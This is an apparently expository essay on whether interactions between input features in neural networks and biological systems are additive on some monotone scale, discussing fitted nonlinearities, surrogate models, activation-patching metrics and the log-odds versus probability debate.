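A more general test does not specify the transformation. Matroid Union's *Signed difference analysis* describes models of the form y = f(Ax), where a theory specifies the matrix A but requires only that f be monotonic. For a two-way table, Ax can list, for each cell, the sum of a value for its row and a value for its column, so under the model the outputs are additive on some monotone scale.

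Linear programming determines whether such a scale exists when the outputs are exact. But if they are noisy averages, two cells may be in the wrong order by chance, and until recently researchers had no statistical procedure for handling this. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2026) presents a test of whether, and to what extent, an interaction is removable. If the observed order of the cells differs from every order that an additive table allows, such a test has to determine whether noise could explain the differences.

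Someone studying a network would need this test for quantities estimated from samples, such as how often a language model gives a certain answer. But the test can give a different result for averages than for individual sentences, as in the two-sentence example.

### Fitting the scale and the effects together

Geneticists often want the scale itself as well as a verdict. They measure things like cell growth or brightness, which have a floor and a ceiling, so mutations whose effects add inside a molecule need not have additive effects on the measurement. They therefore use the model

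y = g(f(x)), with f(x) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢxᵢ + Σ θᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ,

where xᵢ is 1 if mutation i is present and 0 otherwise. The hidden score f(x) is a single number, and the global nonlinearity g turns it into the measurement. Geneticists call the interactions that g produces global epistasis, and those in the pairwise terms specific epistasis.

We don't know either function in advance, so we fit them together. *MoCHI* (Faure and Lehner, 2024) describes software that does this with a small neural network. The first layer computes f, and the next layers compute g as a weighted sum of sigmoids (20 by default). Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once. A bend that affects every mutation tends to go into g, because it is easier to represent with one curve than with a separate term for every pair. The remaining θᵢⱼ are second differences of the hidden score. A large θᵢⱼ marks a pair whose joint effect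 g does not explain.

Faure and Lehner tested this on exon 6 of the human gene FAS, a stretch of the gene that cells can include in the final RNA message or leave out. An earlier experiment had measured how often cells included this exon for all 3,072 combinations of 12 mutations. The model with g and all pairwise terms explained 97% of the variance in held-out combinations. The fitted curve flattened at the top because most combinations gave nearly maximal inclusion.

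The original experimenters used a theory of how exons compete to find seven significant pairwise interactions between neighbouring mutations. All seven were among the 11 largest of the 65 pairwise terms in the new model, although its g was not based on that theory. A linear model without g did not reproduce these results.

The theory also implies a scale. It sets the share of messages that include the exon to exp(f)/(k + exp(f)), where k is a constant. The log-odds of inclusion are then f − log k, so the hidden score f is the log-odds apart from a constant. The measurement was proportional to the logarithm of the share, so the theory's g is the curve from log-odds to log-probability. Faure and Lehner fitted the data with this curve and with a free one that assumed no theory of splicing. The two sets of effects had a correlation of 0.98, which means the free fit recovered nearly the same scale.

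A suitable g can also remove the need for interactions among many features. For 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, a model without g explained 91% of the variance in brightness with 100 terms, some involving five mutations. A model with g explained 94% with 92 terms, none involving more than two mutations. Faure and Lehner conclude that these data probably contain little or no detectable interaction among three or more mutations once g is included. They add that the method needs enough data, and that higher-order terms may predict better when data are sparse.

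### SQUID, a version for trained networks

The same method works when a neural network replaces the laboratory experiment. *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) introduces SQUID, a tool for networks that predict some activity of a DNA sequence, such as how accessible it is in a cell.

SQUID starts from one DNA sequence and makes 100,000 altered copies, changing each letter with a probability of 10%. It runs every copy through the network and records one number for each. If the network outputs a profile along the sequence, the user first has to reduce it to a single number, for example by summing it.

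Next, SQUID fits a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network on these copies. The surrogate has the form g(f(x)), where f is additive or includes pairwise terms and g is a sum of 50 sigmoids. It also has a noise model, whose spread can vary with the predicted output. The network always gives the same output for the same sequence, so this "noise" is whatever the surrogate fails to reproduce. Finally, the user reads the effect of each letter and each pair of letters from the coefficients of f. These steps don't require access to the network's weights or gradients.

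Seitz and colleagues applied SQUID to ResidualBind-32, a network that predicts DNA accessibility in human cell lines. They studied sequences containing TGAGTCA, a binding site for the protein AP-1. Almost any two changes to these seven letters reduced the prediction to near its background level, so further changes could lower it only slightly. An additive surrogate without g can't represent this flattening. For a representative sequence, the squared correlation between surrogate and network was 0.584 without g and 0.862 with it, and the surrogate with g also did better across 50 sequences. The surrogate without g also had a simpler noise model, which assumed the same spread everywhere, so the difference may not be due entirely to g.

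To study interactions, the researchers chose 50 sequences with two AP-1 sites each and compared additive and pairwise surrogates, each with and without g. Pairwise terms improved the predictions on held-out copies whether or not the surrogate had a g, and g improved both kinds of surrogate. The network's outputs therefore had both a bend common to all letters and interactions between particular letters.

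On average, the fitted interactions were positive within a site and negative between sites. One important change is enough to stop AP-1 binding to a site, so a second change there does less harm than an additive model predicts. Changes that disable both sites do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that each site can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

For a sequence with three AP-1 sites, fitting the pairwise surrogate without g gave positive interactions of similar size between every pair of sites. With g, some of the interactions were positive and others negative. The network's output fell quickly towards its floor as sites were lost. Without g, the pairwise terms had to represent that flattening, so the three similar interactions came mostly from the output scale.

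Seitz and colleagues also compared the letter effects with laboratory measurements of single-letter changes at 15 disease-related places in the genome. The table gives the average correlation for three networks.

| Network | Network's own predictions | Surrogate without g | Surrogate with g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.450 | 0.449 | 0.480 |
| Basenji-32 | 0.358 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.391 |

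The surrogate with g predicts the experiments better than the network it approximates. Seitz and colleagues suggest that the surrogate smooths over noise in the network's predictions. This is useful to a biologist, but it may mislead someone who wants to explain the network, because the surrogate leaves out some of what the network computes.

The method takes a lot of computation because it requires many runs of the network and a new fit for every sequence. Each pair of positions has 16 possible combinations of letters, so a sequence of 100 letters has 79,200 pairwise coefficients. In practice, pairwise fits became difficult for sequences longer than about 100 letters.

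### Learning from the ranking alone

We can also avoid fitting g at all. Brookes and colleagues train a model f on the order of the outputs, using the Bradley–Terry loss:

Σ log[1 + exp(−(f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ)))], summed over all pairs with yᵢ > yⱼ.

Each term is small when f gives the input with the larger output a clearly higher score. The outputs appear only in the condition yᵢ > yⱼ. Applying any strictly increasing g to the outputs leaves that condition unchanged, so the loss is the same on every monotone scale.

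To test whether f could recover a hidden score, they returned to the simulated function of eight on/off features. This function had only pairwise interactions before the transformation exp(10f) created many more. They trained a small neural network on the ranking of all 256 outputs, without restricting it to pairwise terms. It recovered the hidden score almost perfectly, apart from a shift and a stretch, and the extra interactions largely disappeared.

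Brookes and colleagues call this "somewhat surprising", because many different functions give the same ranking, and they leave open when such a recovery will succeed. The loss alone can't explain the recovery, because once f ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further. The loss therefore has no minimum, and the result depends on the form of the model and on how training proceeds. So a close match in a simulation with a known answer doesn't guarantee a close match for a trained network.

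The ranking loss is also useful when the data are incomplete. In simulations, models trained with it on a quarter of the possible inputs often ordered the full set almost perfectly, even when the transformation had spread the interactions over nearly all possible terms. On 14 of 15 prediction tasks with real protein data, the ranking loss gave a higher average rank correlation than squared error. But a model can predict the order well and still get the spacing of the scores wrong, and interactions depend on the spacing.

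To apply this to a trained classifier, we could fit an additive f to the ranking of its outputs and then plot the outputs against f. If the points lie on one rising curve, that curve is g. If they scatter widely, an additive score of this kind is not enough to predict the outputs.

### The gradient test in AI Feynman

*AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020) presents a program that looks for additive scales as part of finding formulas for data. The program trains a neural network on the data and examines the network's gradients for signs of simpler structure. One such structure, which the paper calls generalised additivity, is f(x₁, x₂) = F[g(x₁) + h(x₂)].

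Their test uses the derivative condition for smooth functions described earlier. Let u be the logarithm of the ratio of the two partial derivatives. An additive scale requires the mixed derivative u₁₂ to be zero, but in a fitted network it will never be exactly zero, so the program computes

S = u₁₂² / (|u₁₁u₂₂| + u₁₂²).

The score S lies between 0 and 1. If its median over the data is below 0.1, the program treats the function as additive on some scale and looks for formulas for F, g and h. This threshold worked well in the paper's experiments. For x₁x₂, S is 0. For x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂², which has no additive scale, S is 0.2 when both inputs are 1.

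The test fails in ReLU networks, where every derivative of u is zero within a linear piece and S becomes 0/0. Udrescu and colleagues therefore warn users to choose smooth activation functions, and use the hyperbolic tangent in their own networks.

For an existing ReLU network, we can replace derivatives with finite differences, (f(x + d) − f(x − d))/2d, which average the slope over an interval. The step d must be wide enough to cross many boundaries between linear pieces, since a tiny step usually stays within one piece and gives the same useless zeros. But a wide step blurs real changes in slope, so it is worth trying several widths.

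*AI Feynman 2.0* also describes a check that needs no derivatives. If the output has the form F[g(x₁) + h(x₂)], any two inputs with the same g(x₁) + h(x₂) must give the same output. Once we have candidates for g and h, we can look for such pairs and compare the network's outputs on them, whatever its activation function.

### How far the data determine the scale

A fit can succeed without identifying the scale. The opening example, with log-odds of −4, −2, −2 and 0, is additive in log-odds, but raising its probabilities to the power 0.168 also makes them additive, so we can't choose between the two scales from these four outputs. If we add a third feature that also raises the log-odds by 2 and switch on the three features one after another, the log-odds rise in equal steps, but the transformed probabilities rise by 0.19, 0.19 and 0.09, which rules out the power.

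With enough variation in the features, the data determine the additive scale up to a shift and a stretch. Suppose two scales are both additive in two features that vary continuously and both matter. If T converts one scale to the other, the curvature term T″ · f₁ · f₂ must be zero. The slopes f₁ and f₂ are nonzero, so T″ must be zero and T is a straight line. On/off features determine the scale only approximately. Many features with effects of different sizes determine g better than a few with equal effects, because they produce hidden scores at more points along g.

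A flexible g can also hide real interactions. Birnbaum illustrates this with a table of four rows and two columns. Two of the rows are

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Second row | 5 | 8 |
| Third row | 6 | 7 |

The third row is higher in the first column and lower in the second, so no strictly increasing transformation makes the table additive. But a transformation that is allowed to be flat in places can map both 5 and 6 to 6, and both 7 and 8 to 8. The two rows then become identical and, with suitable values for the other entries, the table is additive. A fitted g that is almost flat in those places has nearly the same effect. Birnbaum recommends looking first for violations that no change of scale could remove, and adding constraints, such as requiring one scale to fit several tasks.

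Saturation causes a related problem. Where g is nearly flat, very different hidden scores give almost the same output, so we can't recover the scores accurately. At a probability of 0.99, for example, an error of 0.005 in the output corresponds to an error of about 0.5 in the log-odds. An interaction found only among saturated outputs is therefore weak evidence of a real one.

Finally, a scale may work only in the region where we fitted it. SQUID usually fits its surrogate to altered copies of one sequence, and another sequence may need a different g, just as the effects of x and y in xy + z add on a different scale for each value of z. Sometimes one hidden score is not enough. For mutations in a yeast gene, Faure and Lehner explained about 51% of the variance in cell growth with one hidden score and all pairwise terms. With two hidden scores and a fitted surface in place of a curve, they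 explained 68%.

### Four fits for a trained network

The comparison that Seitz and colleagues used for DNA can serve as a general procedure.

1. Choose the output, the features and their "off" states. With several classes, use a logit difference, because a single logit can contain an arbitrary common shift. With two classes, record log-odds, which lose less to rounding than probabilities.
2. Switch random sets of features on and off within one context, such as a single sentence, and record the network's outputs. Faure and Lehner expect to need at least ten times as many measurements as coefficients. A pairwise model of 20 features has 211 coefficients, apart from those in g, so it needs more than 2,000 inputs.
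3. Check whether any feature, or any group of features switched together, raises the output in some settings of the others and lowers it in others. No monotone g can remove such an interaction.
4. Set some inputs aside for the final comparison and others for checking progress during training and choosing settings such as the learning rate. MoCHI by default uses 10% and 20% of the data for these purposes.
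5. Fit an additive model, an additive model with g, a pairwise model, and a pairwise model with g. Give the sigmoids in g positive weights so that the curve always rises.
6. Compare the share of variance that each model explains on the held-out inputs, using the same output scale for all four.

An example shows why all four fits are necessary. Suppose four features each add 2 to a baseline log-odds of −6, and we record the probability for all 16 combinations, so there is no sampling error.

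| Fit | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Additive | 0.83 |
| Pairwise | 0.98 |
| Additive with g | 1.00 |
| Pairwise with g | 1.00 |

We would conclude from the first two fits alone that the six pairs of features interact, since pairwise terms explain most of what the additive model misses. The third fit shows that a change of scale explains all of it. At a baseline of −4, pairwise terms don't help at all, and both models without g explain 0.95, because the positive and negative interactions cancel. We would miss the curvature there unless we also fitted g.

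In a real network, if the pairwise model with g fits clearly better than the additive model with g, the fitted curve can't explain some of the interactions. Before interpreting the pairwise terms, we should plot the outputs against the hidden score and check that g isn't nearly flat where most of the data lie. Errors that vary systematically with the hidden score suggest that g has the wrong shape. We should also repeat the fit from different random starting weights and in other contexts. Terms that change sign between equally good fits are unreliable. If g changes shape from one sentence to another, the network has no single additive scale for those features, although each sentence may have its own.

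## The arguments for log-odds and for probabilities

Most people who study trained networks choose log-odds or probabilities in advance rather than fitting a scale to the outputs. The arguments for log-odds (or logit differences, when there are many classes) are mostly about how a network produces its output, while the arguments for probabilities are mostly about how people use it.

The argument for log-odds has three premises. First, the last layer of a network is linear, so direct contributions to the final hidden state add in the logits. Second, log-odds have no upper or lower bound. Third, cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers and language models, is computed from log-probabilities. Each premise is at least roughly true, but none implies that the effects of input features are additive in log-odds.

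### The linear last layer

In a transformer, each attention head and each feed-forward layer adds a vector to a running total called the residual stream. Write h for the final total and c₁, c₂, … for the vectors that the components added. If the last layer multiplies h by a matrix whose rows for tokens a and b are w_a and w_b, the logit difference is

z_a − z_b = (w_a − w_b) · h = Σ (w_a − w_b) · cᵢ.

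Each component's direct contribution is one term in this sum. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. If the text repeats "John" and the right answer is "Mary", the component adds 1 to the logit difference in Mary's favour whatever the other components do, but its effect on Mary's probability depends on them. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that a component can easily change a logit difference by a fixed amount, but can't easily multiply it by 1.5 or raise a probability by 20 percentage points.

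However, the formula leaves out the normalisation that most transformers apply to the hidden state before the last layer, typically by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean is linear, but the divisor depends on all the components. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore say that their argument holds "up to layer norm", and *Answer, Assemble, Ace* also limits the additive reading to models without a final normalisation.

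As a simplified example, suppose the normalisation divides h by its length, and the logit difference is 10 times the normalised state's coordinate along one direction. Without two particular components, h has length 3 and is perpendicular to that direction. Each component adds 2 to h along that direction. The logit difference is then 0 with neither component, 10 × 2/√13 = 5.5 with one, and 10 × 4/5 = 8.0 with both. The second difference is −3.1, more than half the size of the effect of one component alone.

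If the rest of the state had length 30 instead of 3, the shortfall would be about 1% of one component's effect. Additivity is therefore a good approximation when each component is small compared with the whole state. A component can also change the logit difference without contributing to it directly. In the example, lengthening the rest of the state from 3 to 4 lowers the logit difference from 8.0 to 7.1. We can restore exact additivity by holding the divisor at its value from one run, but the resulting contributions describe only that run.

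### From components to inputs

Even without normalisation, a linear last layer doesn't make the effects of inputs additive. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The neuron directly adds a single term to the logit, but that term is large only if both words are present, so the two words combine like an AND.

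Each cᵢ can be a nonlinear function of the input, and a sum of such functions can represent almost any function, including XOR. The total effects of components may not add, because later components take the outputs of earlier ones as input. Researchers therefore ablate components together as well as separately.

We therefore have to measure how close log-odds come to being additive in the inputs. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) found that main effects accounted for 87.3% of the variance in one language model's log-odds across varied prompts, and that main and pairwise effects together accounted for 96.8%. To decide between scales, we would also need these shares for the probabilities of the same answers. If the probabilities all lie near the middle of the sigmoid, where the curve is almost straight, the shares will be similar on both scales.

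### No ceiling or floor

Effects on a probability can't add without limit. If the baseline is 0.2 and each of two features alone raises it to 0.7, additivity would require a probability of 1.2 with both. *BELIEF in Dependence* (Brown, Zhang and Meng, 2023) mentions this as a well-known drawback of the linear probability model, which economists use to write a probability as a sum of effects. Log-odds can take any value, so a sum of effects on them always corresponds to a valid probability.

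A related argument for log-odds is that a change of a few percentage points matters more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. *Propensity Inference* compares a rise in unsanctioned behaviour from 1% to 5% with a rise from 50% to 54%. Both are four percentage points, but the first is much larger in relative terms. On the log-odds scale, changes from 1% to 2%, from 33% to 50% and from 96% to 98% are about equal, because each roughly doubles the odds. The paper calls this a desirable property.

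But other scales are unbounded too, including the probit, which Berrington de González and Cox also mention. It replaces a probability with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. The network with log-odds of −4, −2, −2 and 0 has a second difference of 0 in log-odds and 0.26 in probits, and a researcher who wants only an unbounded scale has no reason to prefer one result to the other.

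In a network with a final normalisation, the log-odds do have an upper limit. The normalised state in the earlier example has length 1, so the logit difference cannot exceed 10. This allows a probability of 0.99995, which is high enough for most purposes, but the effects of components shrink well before the logit difference reaches its limit. The first component added raises it by 5.5, and the second by only 2.5.

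### Training on log-probabilities

The cross-entropy loss on a single example is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of the correct class. With two classes, this equals log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the log-odds of the correct class. When the network is badly wrong, d is very negative and the loss is close to −d, so equal increases in d reduce the loss by about the same amount. Once the network is right, the loss flattens out as d increases and p approaches 1. The loss therefore supports using log-probabilities rather than log-odds, if it supports any scale, but the opening example was additive only in log-odds.

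The loss is also a sum over examples and tokens, not over the features within one input. The log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, which is a good reason to use log-probabilities for long answers. But we can't infer from this how two words in the prompt combine.

The form of the loss doesn't determine the scale on which a well-trained network is additive. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 0.1 with neither of two features, 0.3 with either one and 0.5 with both. Cross-entropy and squared error are both lowest when the network predicts exactly these probabilities. The network is then additive in probability but has a second difference of −0.50 in log-odds. Exact predictions are instead additive in log-odds when two features are independent within each of two classes, as in the case that Blücher and colleagues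 considered.

A network that can't match the data exactly might still tend to learn additive log-odds, because sums are easy for its last layer to compute. This is a hypothesis about what networks learn, and it doesn't follow from the formula for the loss.

### Evidence from activation patching

The main practical evidence for logit differences comes from activation patching. A researcher runs a model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and on a corrupted one, such as "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation copied from the clean run, and measures how far the answer moves back towards "Paris".

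In 2023, researchers had no agreed way to measure that movement. Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared probabilities with logit differences in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using models of up to 6 billion parameters, which are now old and small. In one experiment, they tested where GPT-2 XL recalls facts by patching its feed-forward layers. They added up the effects over all layers, then divided the total for the last token of the subject's name by the total for the middle tokens.

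| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio in probability | Ratio in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Added random noise to it | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With random noise, the two measures gave different results about which tokens mattered more. These ratios show that the choice of measure could change a conclusion, but they don't show which measure was right, because nobody knew the true answer.

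A second experiment is more informative because its results can be checked against an earlier study of GPT-2 small. In the task where John gives milk to Mary, that study had found two attention heads that push the model away from the right name. Zhang and Nanda first corrupted the prompt by swapping the names' roles, which left the right name with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for negative effects meant below −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so they missed it when they measured probability. When they instead replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and they missed both heads, though they still detected both with the logit difference.

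The floor at zero probability can also make two components look redundant. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.03 and two heads each subtract 2 from its log-odds. Either head alone lowers the probability by 2.6 percentage points. After one has acted, the other lowers it by only 0.4 points more, even though neither head changes the other's effect on the log-odds.

In their later guide, Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to compute several measures, including at least one that is continuous and roughly linear in the logits, because this takes little compute compared with running the model. They illustrate this by patching GPT-2 medium layer by layer as it completes a sentence about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Around layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly but the probability jumps. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and barely changes at other layers.

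Logit differences can mislead too. The corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a higher logit than the right one, so a patch that damages the model until every token is equally likely raises the logit difference to zero. If the difference was −4 in the corrupted run and +4 in the clean run, this patch appears to restore half of the original behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda think accuracy can be a good measure for testing a finished explanation of how a model does a task, since researchers may specifically want to know whether the model gets the answer right.

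Reporting results on more than one scale has since become a reasonable default. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* uses logits to find components that push an answer down, an effect that a probability near zero can hide. It uses probabilities to compare models whose logits cover different ranges.

### Merged fine-tuning updates

A 2026 study shows what it means to build log-odds into the definition of an interaction. Developers can fine-tune copies of one base model for different tasks, subtract the base model's weights from each copy, and add the resulting updates back to the base model together. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, asked whether two such updates interact. They predict the merged model's logits by adding those of the two singly updated models and subtracting those of the base model. Only then do they apply the softmax. For each token v, "no interaction" therefore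 means that

p_both(v) is proportional to p_first(v) × p_second(v) / p_neither(v).

This rule always produces valid probabilities, and adding the same constant to all of a model's logits doesn't change the result. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and one of them has a probability of 0.2 under the base model and 0.7 after either update alone. The rule predicts 0.96 for the merged model, whereas adding the changes in probability would give an impossible 1.2. Zhu and colleagues call this rule "a chosen operationalization of additivity" and say that other definitions are possible.

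The study defines additivity in logits but measures the size of an interaction in probabilities. It measures departures from the prediction with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions, and divides the result by the divergence between the merged model and the base model. If the observed log-odds are 1 higher than predicted, the divergence from the prediction is more than 30 times as large when the predicted probability is 0.5 as when it is 0.99.

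On prompts about code, the ratio was about 6 percentage points higher for the code and safety updates than for the code and mathematics updates. On mathematics prompts, the gap was only 0.1 points. The gap also depended on the format of the prompt. It was 6.9 points for a set of public coding problems, but fell to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same problems in the instruction template from fine-tuning.

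*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) attributes the fall in the ratio largely to its denominator, because the template greatly increases the updates' main effects. The interaction had therefore not necessarily disappeared. With six merged tasks instead of two, the same template raised the ratio. As with the H-statistic, a change in such a ratio may have little to do with the interaction in its numerator.

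### Counting cases

The best argument for probabilities is that the expected number of incidents and the expected harm from them are linear in probability. If an incident has probability p and does harm H, the expected harm is H × p, so two features have additive effects on the expected harm exactly when they have additive effects on the probability. *Propensity Inference* contrasts a change from 1% to 5% with a change from 50% to 54%. Both add an expected 40 incidents per thousand runs, so someone who has to deal with the incidents may reasonably treat the two changes as equal.

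Probabilities also have the advantage that a feature's effect on the average probability equals the average of its effects on individual prompts. Suppose half of a model's prompts have log-odds of −2 and the other half have log-odds of 2, and a feature adds 2 to all of them. The average probability rises by 0.24, from 0.50 to 0.74, but the log-odds of the average probability rise by only 1.05, not 2. A logistic regression that ignores the two kinds of prompt would estimate the feature's effect as 1.05. *Propensity Inference* reduces this problem by giving each combination of model and test environment its own baseline.

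The standard example comes from public health. Berrington de González and Cox discuss a lung cancer study meant to find out whether people exposed to asbestos needed special help to stop smoking. If the risk with neither exposure is 1, the estimated risk was 10.2 with asbestos only, 21.7 with smoking only and 43.1 with both. Multiplying the separate effects predicts 221, and adding them predicts 30.9. The data were compatible with addition, which would mean that smoking adds about the same absolute risk with or without asbestos. Berrington de González and Cox conclude that special help does not seem necessary.

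The reasoning is sound, but the evidence is weak. Smoking adds an estimated 20.7 units of risk without asbestos exposure and 32.9 with it, but the 95% interval for the joint risk runs from 20 to 89. A gap that is not statistically significant could still matter to a health service.

In the lung cancer figures from VanderWeele and Knol, the choice of scale would change the policy. Smoking multiplies the risk by 8.6 in people without asbestos exposure and by 6.7 in people with it, so on a logarithmic scale smoking seems to matter less for the exposed group. But smoking adds about 38 cases per thousand people in the exposed group and only about 8 in the unexposed group. If these effects are causal and quitting removes the added risk, helping exposed smokers quit prevents more than four times as many cancers per person as helping unexposed smokers quit.

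People also tend to think about outcomes rather than log-odds. In *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model*, which studies how friendship networks change, Gotthardt and Steglich (2026) point out that theories of friendship are about which ties form and which last.

Still, we have to choose the right event before using its probability. Suppose a company runs a model 20 times and even one incident would be a disaster. Increasing the incident rate per run from 1% to 5% raises the chance of at least one incident from 18% to 64%, if the runs are independent. Increasing it from 50% to 54% makes almost no difference, because an incident was already nearly certain. And if a language model always outputs its most likely token, its behaviour depends only on which token ranks first, so a large change in probability may have no effect.

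### The dispute over compression

The disagreement about scales has a long history in economics and political science, where researchers often use logistic regression to model yes-or-no outcomes. With an interaction, the model is

log-odds = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₁₂x₁x₂.

Many researchers tested for an interaction by looking at β₁₂, the coefficient of the product term. Ai and Norton objected to this in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (2003). They define the interaction effect as the mixed derivative of the probability, which for this model is

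β₁₂ p(1−p) + (β₁ + β₁₂x₂)(β₂ + β₁₂x₁) p(1−p)(1−2p).

The interaction effect on probability follows from applying the chain rule to the sigmoid. Because the sigmoid is curved, this effect can be nonzero when β₁₂, the coefficient of the product term, is zero. It can also vary from person to person and have the opposite sign to β₁₂. For example, let β₀ be −4, β₁ and β₂ be 2, and β₁₂ be −0.5. For on/off features, the second difference is −0.5 in log-odds but +0.157 in probability. Brown and colleagues add that no other nonlinear scale avoids the problem. A zero coefficient for the product term is equivalent to no interaction in probability only if the scale is a linear function of probability.

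Ai and Norton's formula correctly calculates the interaction in probability, but it doesn't prove that probability is the right scale. Researchers who want the interaction in log-odds can still read it from β₁₂.

Political scientists have argued about whether an interaction is real if it comes only from the S-shaped curve. They call the cause compression, because the curve shrinks effects as the probability approaches 0 or 1. In *The Effect of Registration Laws and Education on U.S. Voter Turnout* (1991), Nagler argued that an earlier conclusion, that strict registration laws deter less educated Americans the most, was an artefact of the method. A model with an S-shaped curve tends to produce this result by itself, because an obstacle lowers the probability of voting less for people who are almost certain to vote.

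Berry, DeMeritt and Esarey defended such interactions in *Testing for Interaction in Binary Logit and Probit Models* (2010). They argued that when a theory is about the probability of an event, one variable's effect on that probability can depend strongly on another variable even without a product term. A significant product term is neither necessary nor sufficient for a meaningful interaction in probability. They also thought researchers who expect an interaction from compression alone could leave out the product term.

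Rainey disputed that last piece of advice in *Compression and Conditional Effects* (2016), because a model without a product term is biased towards finding an interaction in probability. For example, the earlier probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 have no interaction in probability. But if the four groups are equally large, a logistic regression without a product term fits 0.121, 0.279, 0.279 and 0.521, which have an interaction of +0.084. More data would not correct the error. With a product term, the model can fit all four probabilities exactly, so the estimated interaction is correctly zero.

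Gotthardt and Steglich name two sources of an interaction in probability. An interaction is conceptual if the effects already interact in the score that the model turns into a probability, and mechanical if it comes only from the curve that converts the score. In their friendship data, returning someone's friendship and having friends in common reinforced each other in forming new ties, but partly substituted for each other in maintaining existing ones. The curve tends to produce this contrast, because new ties usually have a low probability of forming and existing ties a high probability of lasting.

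They call a third source scaling-induced. It arises when the size of the score's random part differs between people or situations, which stretches or shrinks the same effect. A network's final normalisation has a similar result because its divisor varies between inputs.

Calling an interaction "mechanical" does not mean it is unreal. The conceptual and mechanical sources can also be hard to tell apart from the result. For example, the probabilities 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 show no interaction, because the curve exactly cancels a conceptual interaction of −0.50 in log-odds. The two labels depend on treating log-odds as the starting point. In social science, that is often an assumption about people's hidden preferences. It has a firmer basis in a classifier, because the network computes logits before applying the softmax.

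### Questions and facts

Much of the disagreement is about which question to ask, rather than about what the network outputs. Suppose the network with log-odds of −4, −2, −2 and 0 accurately predicts machine failures. Removing one feature prevents 381 failures per thousand machines if the other is present, but only 101 if it is absent. An engineer with a limited budget should take this interaction into account, even though it comes only from converting log-odds to probabilities. A researcher who wants to know whether the network contains a detector for the pair would find no evidence of one in these numbers.

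Nagler and Berry and colleagues are also partly asking different questions. One is whether a registration law discourages some people more strongly than others, and the other is whose probability of voting it changes most. The correct answers to these questions can differ.

Whether the four true probabilities have a second difference of zero is a question of fact, and Rainey's objection is that a model that assumes a particular curve can give the wrong result. For a classifier, we can usually avoid this problem by reading the four probabilities directly instead of fitting a regression. The problem returns when we use a limited number of runs to estimate how often a language model does something.

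Several claims in the case for log-odds are also factual. We can measure how much the divisor in the final normalisation varies, and test whether an additive model explains more of the variance in log-odds than in probabilities. The answers may differ between networks, and between sets of features in the same network, but none of them would give a health service a reason to count odds instead of patients.

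## Whether an additive scale shows how the network computes

If two features' effects add on some scale, that is a fact about the network's outputs. It doesn't establish that the network internally processes the features separately and then adds the results on that scale.

The best argument that an additive scale shows how a network computes is based on simplicity. Ten on/off features have 1,024 combinations, but an additive description needs only 11 numbers. If those 11 numbers and one smooth curve reproduce every output, the fit is unlikely to be a coincidence, because few tables that large are additive on any scale. The simplest explanation is that the network adds the features' contributions.

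This reasoning has worked well in molecular biology, where the hidden score often has a physical meaning. In the simplest thermodynamic model of a protein binding to DNA, the log-odds of finding the protein attached are a constant minus the binding energy, measured in units of the thermal energy. If two changes to the DNA each weaken the binding by a fixed amount of energy, their effects add in the log-odds of binding, however the measured output behaves. Chemists can also measure binding energies in other ways, so a good fit is not the only evidence for the additive scale. The reasoning also worked for Faure and Lehner's splicing data, where the fitted scale nearly matched the one that a theory of splicing predicts.

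In these cases, the researchers were studying molecules and had a reason to expect additivity before they fitted anything. Because binding is additive in the energy, a network that predicts it accurately must have outputs that are too, however it computes them. The simplest explanation for a network's additive outputs may therefore be its training data.

### Three ways to compute a product

Two networks can compute the product of two positive numbers, x and y, in different ways. One, the logarithm network, computes log x and log y in separate hidden units, adds them and exponentiates the sum. The other, the multiplying network, multiplies x by y in a single step, as the gated layers of many language models can.

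Someone who searches for an additive scale will find the logarithm for both networks. Inferring the mechanism from this scale gives the right answer for the logarithm network but the wrong one for the multiplying network, which never computes a logarithm or adds anything. More data or a better detector would not help, because the two networks give the same output for every input. Their outputs therefore also agree after any transformation, so no output scale can tell them apart.

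The multiplying network does at least keep x and y apart until it combines them. But a third network could compute the same product with two hidden units that square their inputs:

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4.

A network can multiply two positive features, x and y, by using one hidden unit to compute ((x + y)/2)² and another to compute ((x − y)/2)², then subtracting the second from the first. For 3 and 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. The output is additive on a log scale because log(xy) = log x + log y, but both hidden units mix the two features from the start. An additive scale therefore doesn't show that a network processes the features separately.

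We can't identify a network's computation by choosing the simplest one that fits its outputs, because which is simplest depends on the operations the network has available. A sum of logarithms may be the simplest description of the outputs, but multiplying takes fewer steps if the network has units that multiply. We can't determine from the outputs alone which operations are available.

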